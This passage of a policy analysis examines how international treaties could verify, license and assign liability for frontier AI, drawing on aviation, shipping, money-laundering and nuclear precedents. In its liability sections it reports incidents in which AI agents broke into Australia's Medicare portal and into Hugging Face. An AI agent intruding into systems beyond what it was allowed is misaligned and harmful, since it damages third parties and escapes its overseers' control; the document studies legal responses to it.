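Drafters can still delay the problem. They can let the parties lower the threshold without renegotiating the treaty, just as the Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority tighten limits on chemicals for everyone. They can also bring as many existing chips as possible under supervision while the facilities that house them are still large enough to find. A rule based on what a model can do would stay useful longer than one based on computation, but inspectors would need access to the model to apply it, and a state would have to consent to that access too.

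### Checking limits on research

Better algorithms erode a compute threshold, so some proposals would also restrict research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers have drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. His catalogue lists 28 ways to gain confidence that states are keeping such restrictions. Eight target secret projects and include whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and international search warrants. Twelve, including resident auditors and automated code reviews, apply to organisations that have declared themselves. Five check what declared chips are doing, and the last three aim to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher does not claim that all 28 are ready or desirable, and he warns that governments could misuse some for political surveillance.

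Restrictions on research are harder to check than restrictions on large training runs. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to produce about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, and he knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Researchers are easier to find, since perhaps only tens of thousands have the relevant skills. He therefore considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to uncover secret projects. The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and a treaty could offer similar rewards along with asylum for informants and their families.

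This advantage may not last. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer people could report it. Scher notes, however, that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring researchers. But inspectors can only monitor AI systems on chips they already know about.

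## Licensing: certifying countries in place of companies

From reports and inspections, officials mostly learn what a developer has already done, whereas licensing lets them stop a model before it is trained or released. In an international system, the choice of licence holder is very important because it determines whom an enforcer would have to shut down.

### Three ways to issue a licence

The most direct design is a world body that licenses companies. A developer in Seoul would apply to it as an airline applies to its national regulator. But the body would depend on the South Korean government to outlaw unlicensed development and shut down a developer that ignored a refusal. It would also need close access to the most advanced systems to judge their safety. Trager and colleagues think such access would probably spread technical secrets, and they expect governments with leading developers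 to do the checking themselves.

Governments could instead license their own companies and accept each other's licences, which is known as mutual recognition. Chinese law accepts foreign flight crews' licences if the standards behind them at least match the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical goods, has its testing bodies review one another and does not let countries repeat each other's tests. Under mutual recognition, every licence keeps the full force of national law, but nobody can correct a lax regulator abroad. A government that wanted to attract developers could issue licences on easy terms, and other countries would have to accept the resulting models or withdraw recognition one by one.

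Under the third design, known as jurisdictional certification, a world body certifies that a government licenses its AI developers properly, and the government continues to enforce the rules on those developers. Outside judgment adds credibility. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his inspectors to a lift company's and remarked that a notice saying the owner had inspected the lift might be less convincing. But a government could ignore the world body's verdict unless the certificate was valuable. Trager and colleagues would make it valuable by tying it to trade.

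### How the certification plan works

Their plan has five steps:

1. **Common standards.** Governments with leading AI companies set up regulators, help other countries do the same, and agree on minimum rules.
2. **Certification.** An International AI Organization (IAIO) checks whether each country has put the rules into law and can reliably enforce them.
3. **Import bans.** Participating countries allow the sale of AI products only if every country in the supply chain holds a certificate.
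4. **Export controls.** They also refuse to send advanced chips, models and other inputs to countries without one.
5. **Enforcement as a condition.** A country can obtain or keep its certificate only if its own law contains these import and export rules.

The common standards could require three kinds of national licence. The first covers models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The 2023 plan gives 10²⁴ operations as an example, a hundredth of New York's later threshold. The developer would describe the training method, data and hardware in advance, and the regulator could check that the project ran on that hardware. The second licence covers the company, and depends on its security and its record of compliance. The third covers data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres could not serve unlicensed companies or projects, so a developer that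 tried to avoid the first two licences would have to find a data centre willing to risk losing its licence.

Small countries may be unable to run such a system. The IAIO could monitor companies for them at their request, while their governments remained responsible for penalties. This would make joining cheaper, and it would not require an authority above the state because each state would choose to be helped.

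### Why the fifth step changes the incentives

The fifth step, a form of mandatory outcasting, tries to overcome governments' usual reluctance to punish another country at their own expense. Every member's law already contains the bans and ties them to the IAIO's list, so once the IAIO removes a country, customs officers can apply the bans without any government making a new decision. A member that wanted to spare the offender would have to stop enforcing its own law and risk its certificate, or persuade enough other members to change the rules.

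A numerical example shows this arrangement's strength and its main danger. Suppose an agreement has one large member and nine small ones. Enforcing the bans costs each small member 2 a year in lost trade with uncertified countries. Its trade with the large member is worth 1.5 a year, and its trade with each of the other eight small members 0.1. If it stopped enforcing, it would lose its certificate and with it 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 in trade, more than the 2 it would regain, so it does better to enforce.

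If the large member leaves, the small members have to ban its products too, which raises the cost of staying from 2 to 3.5. A small member that also leaves loses only its trade with the other eight, worth 0.8, so they all have reason to leave. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a key state's departure might set off such a cascade, which could loosen the agreement or end it. They also expect the fifth step to make the agreement harder to launch, but report that similar requirements have worked well in parts of shipping regulation.

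The second step is also weak because people at the IAIO still have to decide that a country has failed, even if the bans that follow are automatic. If the country were the United States or China, every member would know that removing it from the list would close a huge market. Governments that would once have avoided imposing sanctions might instead press the IAIO to keep issuing the certificate. Trager and colleagues suggest giving the countries with the most advanced AI industries extra influence over the organisation, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. This might persuade those countries to join, but it would also make a negative verdict against them less likely.

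### Whether trade law permits the bans

The plan would restrict trade between countries that have promised each other access to their markets. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions are compatible with WTO rules, at least at first sight. Those rules let governments restrict trade to protect life or health, as long as the measure is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism, and make exceptions for essential security interests. A separate agreement on technical barriers to trade relies heavily on international standards, so a government that applied an IAIO standard would probably have a better defence than one that applied its own.

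The restrictions might still have to pass a necessity test. A WTO panel would consider the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it and how far it restricts trade. It would also ask whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the controls would probably pass if they effectively reduced the risks. But a country that banned software containing an uncertified model, while anyone could download the model itself, might struggle to show that the ban contributed much to safety.

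### Making chips the reward

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only certified countries could import the most advanced AI chips. It follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. The agency he proposes would look more closely at individual companies and data centres than the IAIO would, and might eventually inspect them, though he regards the difference as one of degree.

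The main advantage of a chip ban is that few governments need to act. An import ban on AI products is a serious threat only if most large markets adopt it, whereas a chip ban depends on the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, where the critical suppliers are based. Belfield reports that many steps in chip production have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear-related goods under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. If the only maker of a chipmaking machine refuses to sell, the buyer cannot get one elsewhere, even if the suppliers at every other step are willing to sell.

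The rule would also leave most trade alone. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that these chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips. Belfield would start with a registry of their owners, which might need reports from only six companies, and add random audits. Later, chips could be required to answer a coded signal, and the delay would show whether each chip was roughly where its owner claimed. A chip smuggled from Europe to China would take slightly longer to answer a signal sent from Europe than one that had stayed there.

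Belfield thinks suppliers would take part because they would not want to equip a "compute haven", which would undercut their own regulation as a tax haven undercuts taxes. He accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and research into methods that need fewer chips. It would also divide countries into those that may have a powerful technology and those that may not, which is an old complaint against the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Writing in 2024, he expected that the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. Such an agency would mostly certify countries that were already inclined to regulate, and would leave out China, one of the two countries that matter most.

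He also argues that countries cannot usefully stockpile chips, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. This is a good argument about companies that want to stay at the frontier, but it is weaker when the concern is a country reaching a fixed dangerous ability, because better algorithms let the same chips do more each year. A country excluded in 2027 might fall further behind the leaders and still reach that ability in 2029 with the chips it already had.

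### What happened in aviation

ICAO audits governments using a list of questions (790 in the edition that applied from 2022 to 2024), and a country's score is the share of applicable questions rated satisfactory. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, the average score of 159 countries rose from 62.47 percent in 2014 to 68.67 percent in 2024. Countries scored 78.3 percent on basic aviation law, 63.1 percent on surveillance and 57.1 percent on resolving the safety problems they find. An AI certifier should expect the same pattern, since passing a law is easier than applying it to a powerful company.

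When ICAO audited countries again, scores rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15. A certificate can therefore remain in force after the regulator behind it has become worse. According to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the programme carried out 20 audits and other activities in 2025, and had seven postponements. At that pace, it would need almost ten years to reach all 193 members once. The official who oversees the audits sees a clear need to explore time limits on old results. AI certificates would need expiry dates from the start, because a regulator that understood the models of 2024 might not understand those of 2026.

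The pressure on governments comes largely from countries that control access to big markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, assesses foreign aviation authorities itself. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* says these assessments judge whether a country can meet ICAO standards, not whether individual airlines can. If a country fails, it gets a Category 2 rating, and its airlines can generally keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. American airlines also cannot put their own flight codes on those airlines' flights.

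Mexico received this rating in May 2021 (Broderick and Ranson, 2021, *FAA Announces Downgrade Of Mexico's Safety Rating*) and did not regain the higher one until September 2023 (AviTrader, 2023). For more than two years, Mexican airlines could not expand in their most important foreign market because of failings at their regulator. This was hard on well-run airlines, but it gave the industry a reason to demand a better regulator. The limited penalty is worth copying. An AI agreement could freeze new products from a failing country before banning those already in use, which would make governments less reluctant to act.

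Aviation's safety record is encouraging but hard to interpret. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. ICAO credits better technology as well as oversight. Averages can also hide rare disasters. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* reports that fatal accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single accident killed 260 people. If the worst AI accidents are also rare and very large, years of good audit scores would be little evidence of the risk.

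### Shipping and money laundering

Shipping companies can choose their regulator, because a ship comes under the law of the country where its owner registers it. Many owners choose a "flag of convenience", the flag of a country with low fees or light rules. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage, mostly for owners based elsewhere. AI developers might likewise move to whichever certified country scrutinized them least.

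The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, audits governments but cannot punish them. The pressure comes from ports, which can detain substandard ships or refuse them entry. Trager and colleagues add that ships calling at a non-compliant country's ports may face costly inspections elsewhere. European and Canadian inspectors, who coordinate under a 1982 agreement, have recently detained ships in about 4 percent of inspections. They hold ships to the main safety treaties even if the flag country has not joined them, so an owner gains little by registering a ship in a country outside the treaties.

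The inspectors can do this because the ship is in front of them, and they can see a cracked hull whatever the certificate says. Officials could similarly test an AI model that a foreign company offered in their country, but testing would not show whether the company had protected the weights from theft or trained a more dangerous model that it kept to itself. For that, they would depend on the regulator in the company's home country.

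The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up to fight money laundering, evaluates countries against 40 recommendations and checks whether they achieve 11 practical outcomes. It puts countries with weak systems on a "grey" or "black" list, and banks then tend to examine customers from those countries more closely or avoid them. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. Some of that fall may have other causes, since weak institutions can drive investors away even without a listing.

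Governments appear to respond. The share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, according to Trager and colleagues, who caution that it is hard to measure whether money laundering itself declined. The FATF comes closest to showing that a negative assessment can harm a country without a treaty or customs enforcement. Its assessments take effect through banks, which could put their own licences at risk by ignoring them. Cloud companies and chip sellers could play the banks' role for AI.

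The IAIO would still be more ambitious than ICAO or the IMO. Neither agency's audit automatically closes a border, because each government decides how to treat a country that does badly. Under the fifth step of the plan, members would give up much of that freedom. The record of aviation and shipping therefore supports auditing governments and making market access depend on standards, but it offers less support for penalizing countries automatically when they do badly in an audit.

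### A model released as a download

Aircraft, ships and bank transfers all pass through places where someone can stop them, but a model might not. For example, a laboratory in an uncertified country could train a frontier model and publish its weights on a website.

1. A software company in a certified country downloads them. If the model consists of a trillion numbers stored in one byte each, this takes about two hours and 13 minutes on a one-gigabit connection. Nothing passes through customs.
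2. The company trains the model a little further, renames it and builds it into an accounting program.
3. It offers the program in a second certified country, where the law bans products containing AI from uncertified countries. The company declares that the model is its own.
4. The importer sees an accounting program from a certified country, and has no simple way to tell where the model came from.

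The border check fails at the first step, and the later checks depend on the company's honesty. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They describe a similar problem in timber, where certified and uncertified planks look alike, so the Forest Stewardship Council allows only certified businesses to handle certified wood at each stage. Developers can mark digital files to show their origin, but this mainly helps sellers who want to prove it, because a seller with something to hide can leave the mark out.

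The ban would have some effect. The government of the company in the example can search its records and fine it for a false declaration, so large companies would probably avoid the model and the laboratory would lose them as customers. But a laboratory that gives its model away may not be counting on those customers. The ban also does nothing about people who use the model without selling anything, such as a criminal who downloads it to break into hospital computers. If he lives in the uncertified country, the victims' governments cannot easily prosecute him.

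In his Brookings essay, the former FCC chairman called the unlicensed use of freely available models "pirate AI", after pirate radio. The comparison understates the difficulty, because a pirate station can be detected by its signal, while a model can run undetected on a private computer. Publication also can't be undone, so copies remain in circulation even if the laboratory's country later reforms its law and earns a certificate.

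For this reason a licence has to take effect before publication, in certified countries as well. Trager and colleagues want regulators to control access to finished models and prevent forbidden modifications, but no regulator can do this once anyone can download the weights. The common standards would need to require separate approval for publishing the weights. Few countries are ready for this. The World Internet Conference found that only 5 of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements in the category that includes the governance of open-source models.

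Controls on computing can apply earlier, because the laboratory needs a large number of chips before it has any weights to publish. Belfield argues that frontier training is too expensive for academic groups, start-ups or volunteer projects, so frontier models have to come from very large companies or governments. The laboratory might rent chips abroad, but the data-centre licence is meant to prevent this by barring providers in certified countries from serving unlicensed developers. A provider can also close a customer's account the same day, while a country that has sold a chip cannot easily get it back.

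| Where governments apply control | What they can stop | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of AI products | Open sales by companies that declare the model | Private downloads and disguised copies |
| Chip exports | Future training runs that need new chips | Training on chips the country already has |
| Cloud access | Training and large-scale use on rented chips | Use on privately owned computers |
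| Approval before publication | Releases by developers in certified countries | Releases from everywhere else |

Chips and cloud access are the better places to concentrate enforcement against dangerous models, though controls on both will weaken as such models come to need less computing power. Import bans are more useful for keeping competition fair between certified developers and foreign rivals that spend less on safety. None of the four controls can recall a model that is already public.

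### Mutual recognition in late 2026

Countries could begin with mutual recognition while they argue about certification, but by late 2026 they had made little progress. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for recognising certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing rules across borders. This figure overstates progress on AI licensing, because the assessment gives credit for joining general accreditation agreements. Most of the countries also had little for others to recognise, since only 5 of the 24 had fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment, a category that includes approval before release and the power to suspend a system.

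Governments have gone further with testing. In 2024 several formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to coordinate evaluations and test models together. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that governments increasingly evaluate models on their own, often focusing on the risks that matter most to them. If Britain finds a model safe in one respect, that may be little help to a Japanese regulator worried about a different risk.

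A related obstacle, according to the World Internet Conference, is that the same model can get different results under different tests. It recommends that countries first compare methods and run joint evaluations, and only gradually explore recognising each other's results. This order makes sense because a shared test saves developers and regulators from repeating work, and a government that accepts a foreign result can still refuse the licence. Recognising a foreign licence means giving up the power to refuse, which governments are unlikely to do until they trust the foreign regulator.

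## Liability: making the responsible party pay across borders

Under a liability rule, nobody has to approve a model in advance, so governments do not have to trust each other's licences. But liability depends on a court that can hear the case without the defendant's consent, a defendant with enough money to cover the damages, and an officer who can seize the money if the defendant refuses to pay. Within a country, the state supplies the court and the officer, and it can make companies buy insurance so that there is money to collect.

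When harm crosses a border, the defendant may be outside the jurisdiction of the victim's court and keep its money in a country that won't enforce the court's judgment. Some treaties deal with this by making governments pay each other, while others make companies pay under rules that every member country's courts apply.

### Governments that pay each other

The strongest treaty of the first kind covers falling satellites. Under the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), a state is "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground caused by objects it launches or that private parties launch from its territory, so victims do not have to prove fault. The injured state presents its claim through diplomats. If the two governments cannot settle within a year, either can demand a three-member commission, and the other cannot block it by refusing to appoint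 a member. But the commission's award is binding only if both states have agreed to be bound by it. Otherwise they need only consider it in good faith, and in either case the treaty provides no way to force payment.

On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada and scattered radioactive debris across the country's north. The Japanese space agency, JAXA, published the official documents in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) explains that the claim left out interest and any staff and equipment costs Canada would have had anyway. After three rounds of talks, the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement", without expressly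 accepting liability. Canada recovered about half of its claim and 21 percent of its costs, more than three years after the crash.

The Soviet Union paid a smaller country over a crashed satellite, though that country had no means of forcing it to, which is some evidence that state liability can work. But the sum was tiny for the Soviet Union, and nobody could seriously dispute whose satellite it was. Moscow had registered the launch with the United Nations, and one of the fragments had Cyrillic lettering on it, whereas AI agents do not leave such evidence of who is responsible for them.

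Canada also had to argue that its losses counted as damage. The convention covers death, injury, and loss of or damage to property, but Canada had spent mostly on finding and removing debris. It argued that the radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use. The settlement left the question open. If an AI agent broke into a government's computers, that government would face a similar argument, because much of its cost would come from finding out what the agent had done.

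Where no such treaty applies, an injured state can invoke the *no-harm rule*, part of the customary law that binds states because they have long accepted it as law. The rule goes back to the Trail Smelter arbitration of the 1930s. Fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had damaged crops in Washington State, and the tribunal held that a state may not permit such use of its territory if the injury is serious and the evidence clear and convincing. Schwartz and Berlin show that the tribunal found no fitting international precedent and relied mainly on US Supreme Court cases between American states, a domestic analogy that produced a lasting rule. But the tribunal could act only because Canada had agreed to arbitration, whereas the Supreme Court had not needed Tennessee's consent to hear Georgia's complaint about a copper works there.

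The modern rule requires *due diligence*, under which a state must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to others and is at fault only if it does not. In 2010 the International Court of Justice applied this standard to a dispute over a pulp mill that Uruguay had allowed on a river it shares with Argentina, and found that Uruguay had not broken its duty to prevent pollution. A government harmed by an American AI system would have to show that the United States had supervised the developer carelessly. The United States could reply that states have not yet agreed on what careful supervision of AI requires. Lawyers also disagree about whether the rule, which grew out of cases about physical pollution, covers harm done through computer networks.

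### Companies that pay under a treaty

The second kind of treaty began with nuclear power. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, recounts that American companies were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s because an accident could cost more than they owned, and insurers could not predict the damage. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which combined private insurance with a government guarantee. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 applied similar ideas internationally. They have six main parts:

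- *Channelling.* All claims go to the plant's operator. Victims do not have to find out whether the builder or the maker of a valve was to blame.
- *Strict liability.* Victims must prove that the accident caused their loss, but not that the operator was careless.
- *Limits.* The law can cap what the operator owes. Claims also expire, under the revised Paris Convention after 30 years for death and injury and after ten for most other losses.
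- *Compulsory insurance.* The operator must have cover or another financial guarantee in advance.
- *One court.* Normally only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims, including those from victims abroad.
- *Recognition of judgments.* Courts in the other member countries must enforce the result without hearing the case again.

The last two parts replace the missing court and officer. Each member makes its courts and officers available to victims from the other members, so the treaty needs no international police. The system still depends on members keeping their promise, but having an ordinary judge enforce a foreign judgment against a power company is much less dramatic than imposing sanctions on a state.

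In the Paris system, compensation comes in three layers. The operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the country where the plant stands brings the total to €1.2 billion, and the member countries together bring it to €1.5 billion. The revised Vienna Convention requires at least 300 million special drawing rights, an International Monetary Fund unit, which is a little under $450 million. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, in force since 2015, adds a shared fund to which countries contribute mainly according to their nuclear capacity. The United States, Japan, India and Canada have joined this convention, while China belongs to none of these treaties.

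These amounts are small compared with the damage from a major accident. By 2023 the operator of the Fukushima plant, where three reactors melted down in 2011, had paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, dozens of times the Paris total. The conventions also bind only the states that join them. The Soviet Union belonged to neither when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to the other countries that the fallout reached.

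Tran reports that Germany and Austria objected to channelling during the drafting of the Paris Convention because a careless supplier could escape responsibility. A supplier that cannot be sued does have less reason to be careful. The operator can make up for this by inspecting what it buys. But this works only if the operator understands the product and can buy from another supplier, and a hospital that buys access to a frontier model usually cannot examine it.

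### Why tanker owners pay

The treaties on oil pollution have the best record of paying claims, and they work largely by exclusion. Under the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, the registered owner of a tanker is strictly liable for a spill, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. The process is as follows:

1. The owner of a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil buys insurance, and a government certifies it.
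2. Ports in member countries check the certificate. They must require insurance of every such tanker, even one registered in a country outside the treaty.
3. After a spill, victims sue in the country where the damage occurred and can claim directly from the insurer.
4. If the insurance is not enough, a separate fund pays, up to a total of 203 million SDR. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance the fund. Some countries belong to a further fund that raises the total to 750 million SDR, about $1 billion.

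Claimants can collect from the insurer instead of pursuing the owner's assets. This matters because many tankers belong to companies that own nothing else, and the ship may have sunk. The insurer pays because member governments would otherwise stop accepting its certificates, and its customers could no longer trade. A port loses little by refusing entry to an uninsured ship, since an insured one can bring the same oil.

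When a foreign ship pollutes a country's beaches, the victims' own courts hear the case. Under the nuclear treaties, victims would often have to claim in the country where the accident started. An AI treaty would have to choose between these two approaches. Courts where the harm occurred would be easier for victims to use, but they would have to rely on foreign evidence about how the developer trained and monitored the model. Insurance also matters more when these courts hear the case, because compensation has to come from money they can reach.

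| | Space objects | Nuclear plants (Paris system) | Oil tankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The launching state | The operator, then its state, then all members | The owner's insurer, then a fund financed by oil importers |
| Amount | No limit | At least €1.5 billion in all | Up to 203 million SDR, or 750 million in some countries |
| Who decides | Diplomats, then a commission | Courts where the accident happened | Courts where the damage occurred |
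| What makes them pay | Diplomatic pressure | National courts and compulsory insurance | National courts, compulsory insurance and refusal of entry to ports |

Even the oil system has not fully covered some disasters. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, about €172 million was available for compensation, but Spanish courts later put the losses at about €1.6 billion. Tankers that carry oil in violation of sanctions often have doubtful insurance and avoid ports that would check it. The United States stays outside the treaties and applies its own law, which has higher liability limits.

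### Treaties that few states wanted

States have signed several liability treaties and then declined to ratify them. The Basel Protocol of 1999 would make exporters and disposers of hazardous waste pay for accidents during shipment abroad. It needs 20 ratifications to take effect and has only about a dozen, mostly from developing countries. The Lugano Convention of 1993, a European treaty on dangerous activities in general, has nine signatures and no ratifications.

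Governments that considered joining the Basel Protocol had trouble with its insurance requirement because insurers offered little suitable cover. Some governments also objected to the amounts. Joining would also have meant rewriting national liability law. Some developing countries were disappointed that the protocol did not create a proper compensation fund. Waste-exporting countries had the least reason to join, since their companies would pay and the victims would mostly be elsewhere.

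The oil and nuclear treaties made shipowners and reactor operators liable, but in return capped their liability and gave them a single set of rules. The nuclear treaties also protected reactor suppliers from lawsuits. Coastal countries that import oil were also potential victims of spills, so their governments had an interest in both the oil trade and compensation for victims. With AI, the costs would fall mainly on American and Chinese developers, while victims could be anywhere. Those developers might accept a treaty if it protected them from many different national laws, but it would probably also have to cap their liability.

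### Proposals for AI

Tran expects that an effective system for AI would combine strict liability, shared compensation funds, channelling of liability for some kinds of harm, and international risk-sharing. The paper does not propose an institution, because Tran thinks the political and economic barriers to a binding agreement are substantial. Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies buy nuclear-style insurance.

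The hardest design question is whom victims should bring claims against. Tran describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the victims can probably sue the local company, but it may have little money, and the American developer's responsibility is legally unsettled. A nuclear plant has one operator with large assets, but Tran thinks it may be infeasible in practice to find an equivalent in the AI industry, where many companies contribute to one product.

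This seems too pessimistic for one important class of accidents. When a developer runs an agent on its own computers and the agent attacks someone, the developer is plainly the operator. The same is largely true when customers use a model through the developer's service, because the developer can monitor the model and switch it off. A treaty could begin with these cases and leave out models that people download and alter, for which a shared fund may be the only realistic source of compensation.

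A fund also avoids the problem of collecting damages if companies pay into it before any harm occurs. Tran points to the no-fault scheme for people injured by Covid vaccines distributed through Covax, the international vaccine-sharing programme. A levy of ten cents on each dose financed the scheme, and victims could get compensation without suing, even in countries with weak courts. An AI fund could similarly charge developers according to the computing power they use. But a levy that ignored safety records would charge careful and careless developers the same, so it would give them no reason to prevent harm.

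Tran warns that if governments cover the largest losses, the public bears the risk while companies keep the profits. Governments accepted this in the nuclear treaties because they wanted nuclear power. A government that wants its AI companies to lead the world might accept it too, although companies that expect the government to cover their losses have less reason to be careful.

Some proposals would reduce liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that American developers could opt into certification by private bodies that the government authorises. In return, they would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This might improve safety if the certifiers were strict. But if it also blocked lawsuits by foreign plaintiffs, victims abroad could be unable to sue in the country where they can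 most easily collect damages, despite having had no say in the certification standards.

The European Union shows how difficult agreement can be even among states with a common parliament and court. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove that a company's fault had caused their loss. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The Union did revise its general law on defective products. The revised law covers software and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, victims can sue its importer or authorised representative in the Union. However, only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury or damage to property.

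### How Australia could claim today

The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal is a useful test, because both countries have reliable courts and OpenAI can afford to pay. Australia's government has not announced a claim for damages. If it made one, it would go through these steps:

1. **Identify a loss and a legal basis.** Australia would have to show what the breach cost, perhaps the expense of investigating it and securing the website. It would then have to fit the facts into a claim such as negligence. Criminal law is harder to use. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an agent has no legal personality and cannot have intent. Prosecutors would have to prove the intent or knowledge of the company, which is very difficult if nobody there directed or foresaw the attack.
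2. **Choose a court.** An Australian court can generally hear a case about harm suffered in Australia, even if the defendant is abroad. A Californian court has clear authority over OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, and can order it to hand over internal records.
3. **Collect.** If Australia won at home and OpenAI refused to pay, officers could seize whatever it owned in Australia. For the rest, Australia would have to ask a Californian court to recognise the judgment. California usually recognises foreign awards of compensation if the procedure was fair and the foreign court had jurisdiction, but its law on recognition excludes fines and other penalties.

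The third step affects the choice of instrument. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model, in addition to the fines its planned regulator could impose. Such penalties would be almost worthless against a company that has left Australia or was never there, but a judgment for compensation might still be collectable.

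The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which was meant to make recognition of foreign judgments more predictable, would probably not help here. The United States has signed but not ratified it. For accidents, the convention mainly covers death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and generally only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country where the court gave judgment. If an agent running on American computers copies files in Canberra, the harm is intangible and the act arguably took place in America. A treaty on AI liability would therefore need its own rule on recognizing judgments.

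Australia could also complain to the US government. It would have to rely on the no-harm rule and prove a lack of due diligence, and it could not take the case to the International Court of Justice without US consent. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that Australian rules for social media have already angered the Trump administration. Australia might reasonably decide that a quarrel with its main ally would do it more harm than the breach did.

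If the agent had belonged to an American government agency, Australia would have had few options besides diplomacy. A country's courts generally give foreign governments immunity, and the exceptions might not cover a secret intrusion. The American law that lets people sue the federal government for accidents excludes claims that arise in a foreign country.

British Columbia chose the defendant's home court in another case. In September 2026 it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in the federal court in San Francisco over a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* reports that the province accuses the company of failing to warn police about the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, and wants reimbursement for a new school. OpenAI had refused to show provincial officials the conversations, and Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports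 that the lawsuit asks for them. OpenAI could argue that California is an inconvenient place for the trial. If British Columbia wins there, it will not need any other country to recognise the judgment, but it has accepted that American judges, and possibly an American jury, will decide the case.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested, in a flawed environment, models it knew to be dangerous. The state claims that this created a public nuisance and violated its ban on unfair and fraudulent business practices. OpenAI responded, according to Gulf News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face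 hack*, that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

California brought this case using general laws, its own courts and a subpoena against a company within its territory, without an AI treaty or a special liability law. Even with these powers, it has struggled to get information. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The company says it has published a detailed technical report and engaged constructively with the state. A foreign government without the power to issue subpoenas in California would have even more trouble. The suit may help foreign victims indirectly by revealing evidence or forcing OpenAI to improve its controls,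 but California is acting for its own public.

### How much a developer has to fear

Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

$1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion,

so a precaution that removed the risk would be worth up to $1 billion to the world. A company with $50 billion in assets can't lose more than that, however large the judgment. Its expected cost is therefore only $50 million. If victims abroad manage to collect on foreign judgments 30 percent of the time, it falls to $15 million. A company that considered only its liability would reject a $20 million precaution that was worth fifty times as much to everyone else.

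A treaty could make collection certain, but it might not improve this result. Suppose it required full insurance and capped liability at $1.5 billion, close to the Paris total:

| | 1 in 100 chance of $1 billion in harm | 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Expected liability without a treaty, 30 percent collected | $3 million | $15 million |
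| Expected liability under the treaty | $10 million | $1.5 million |

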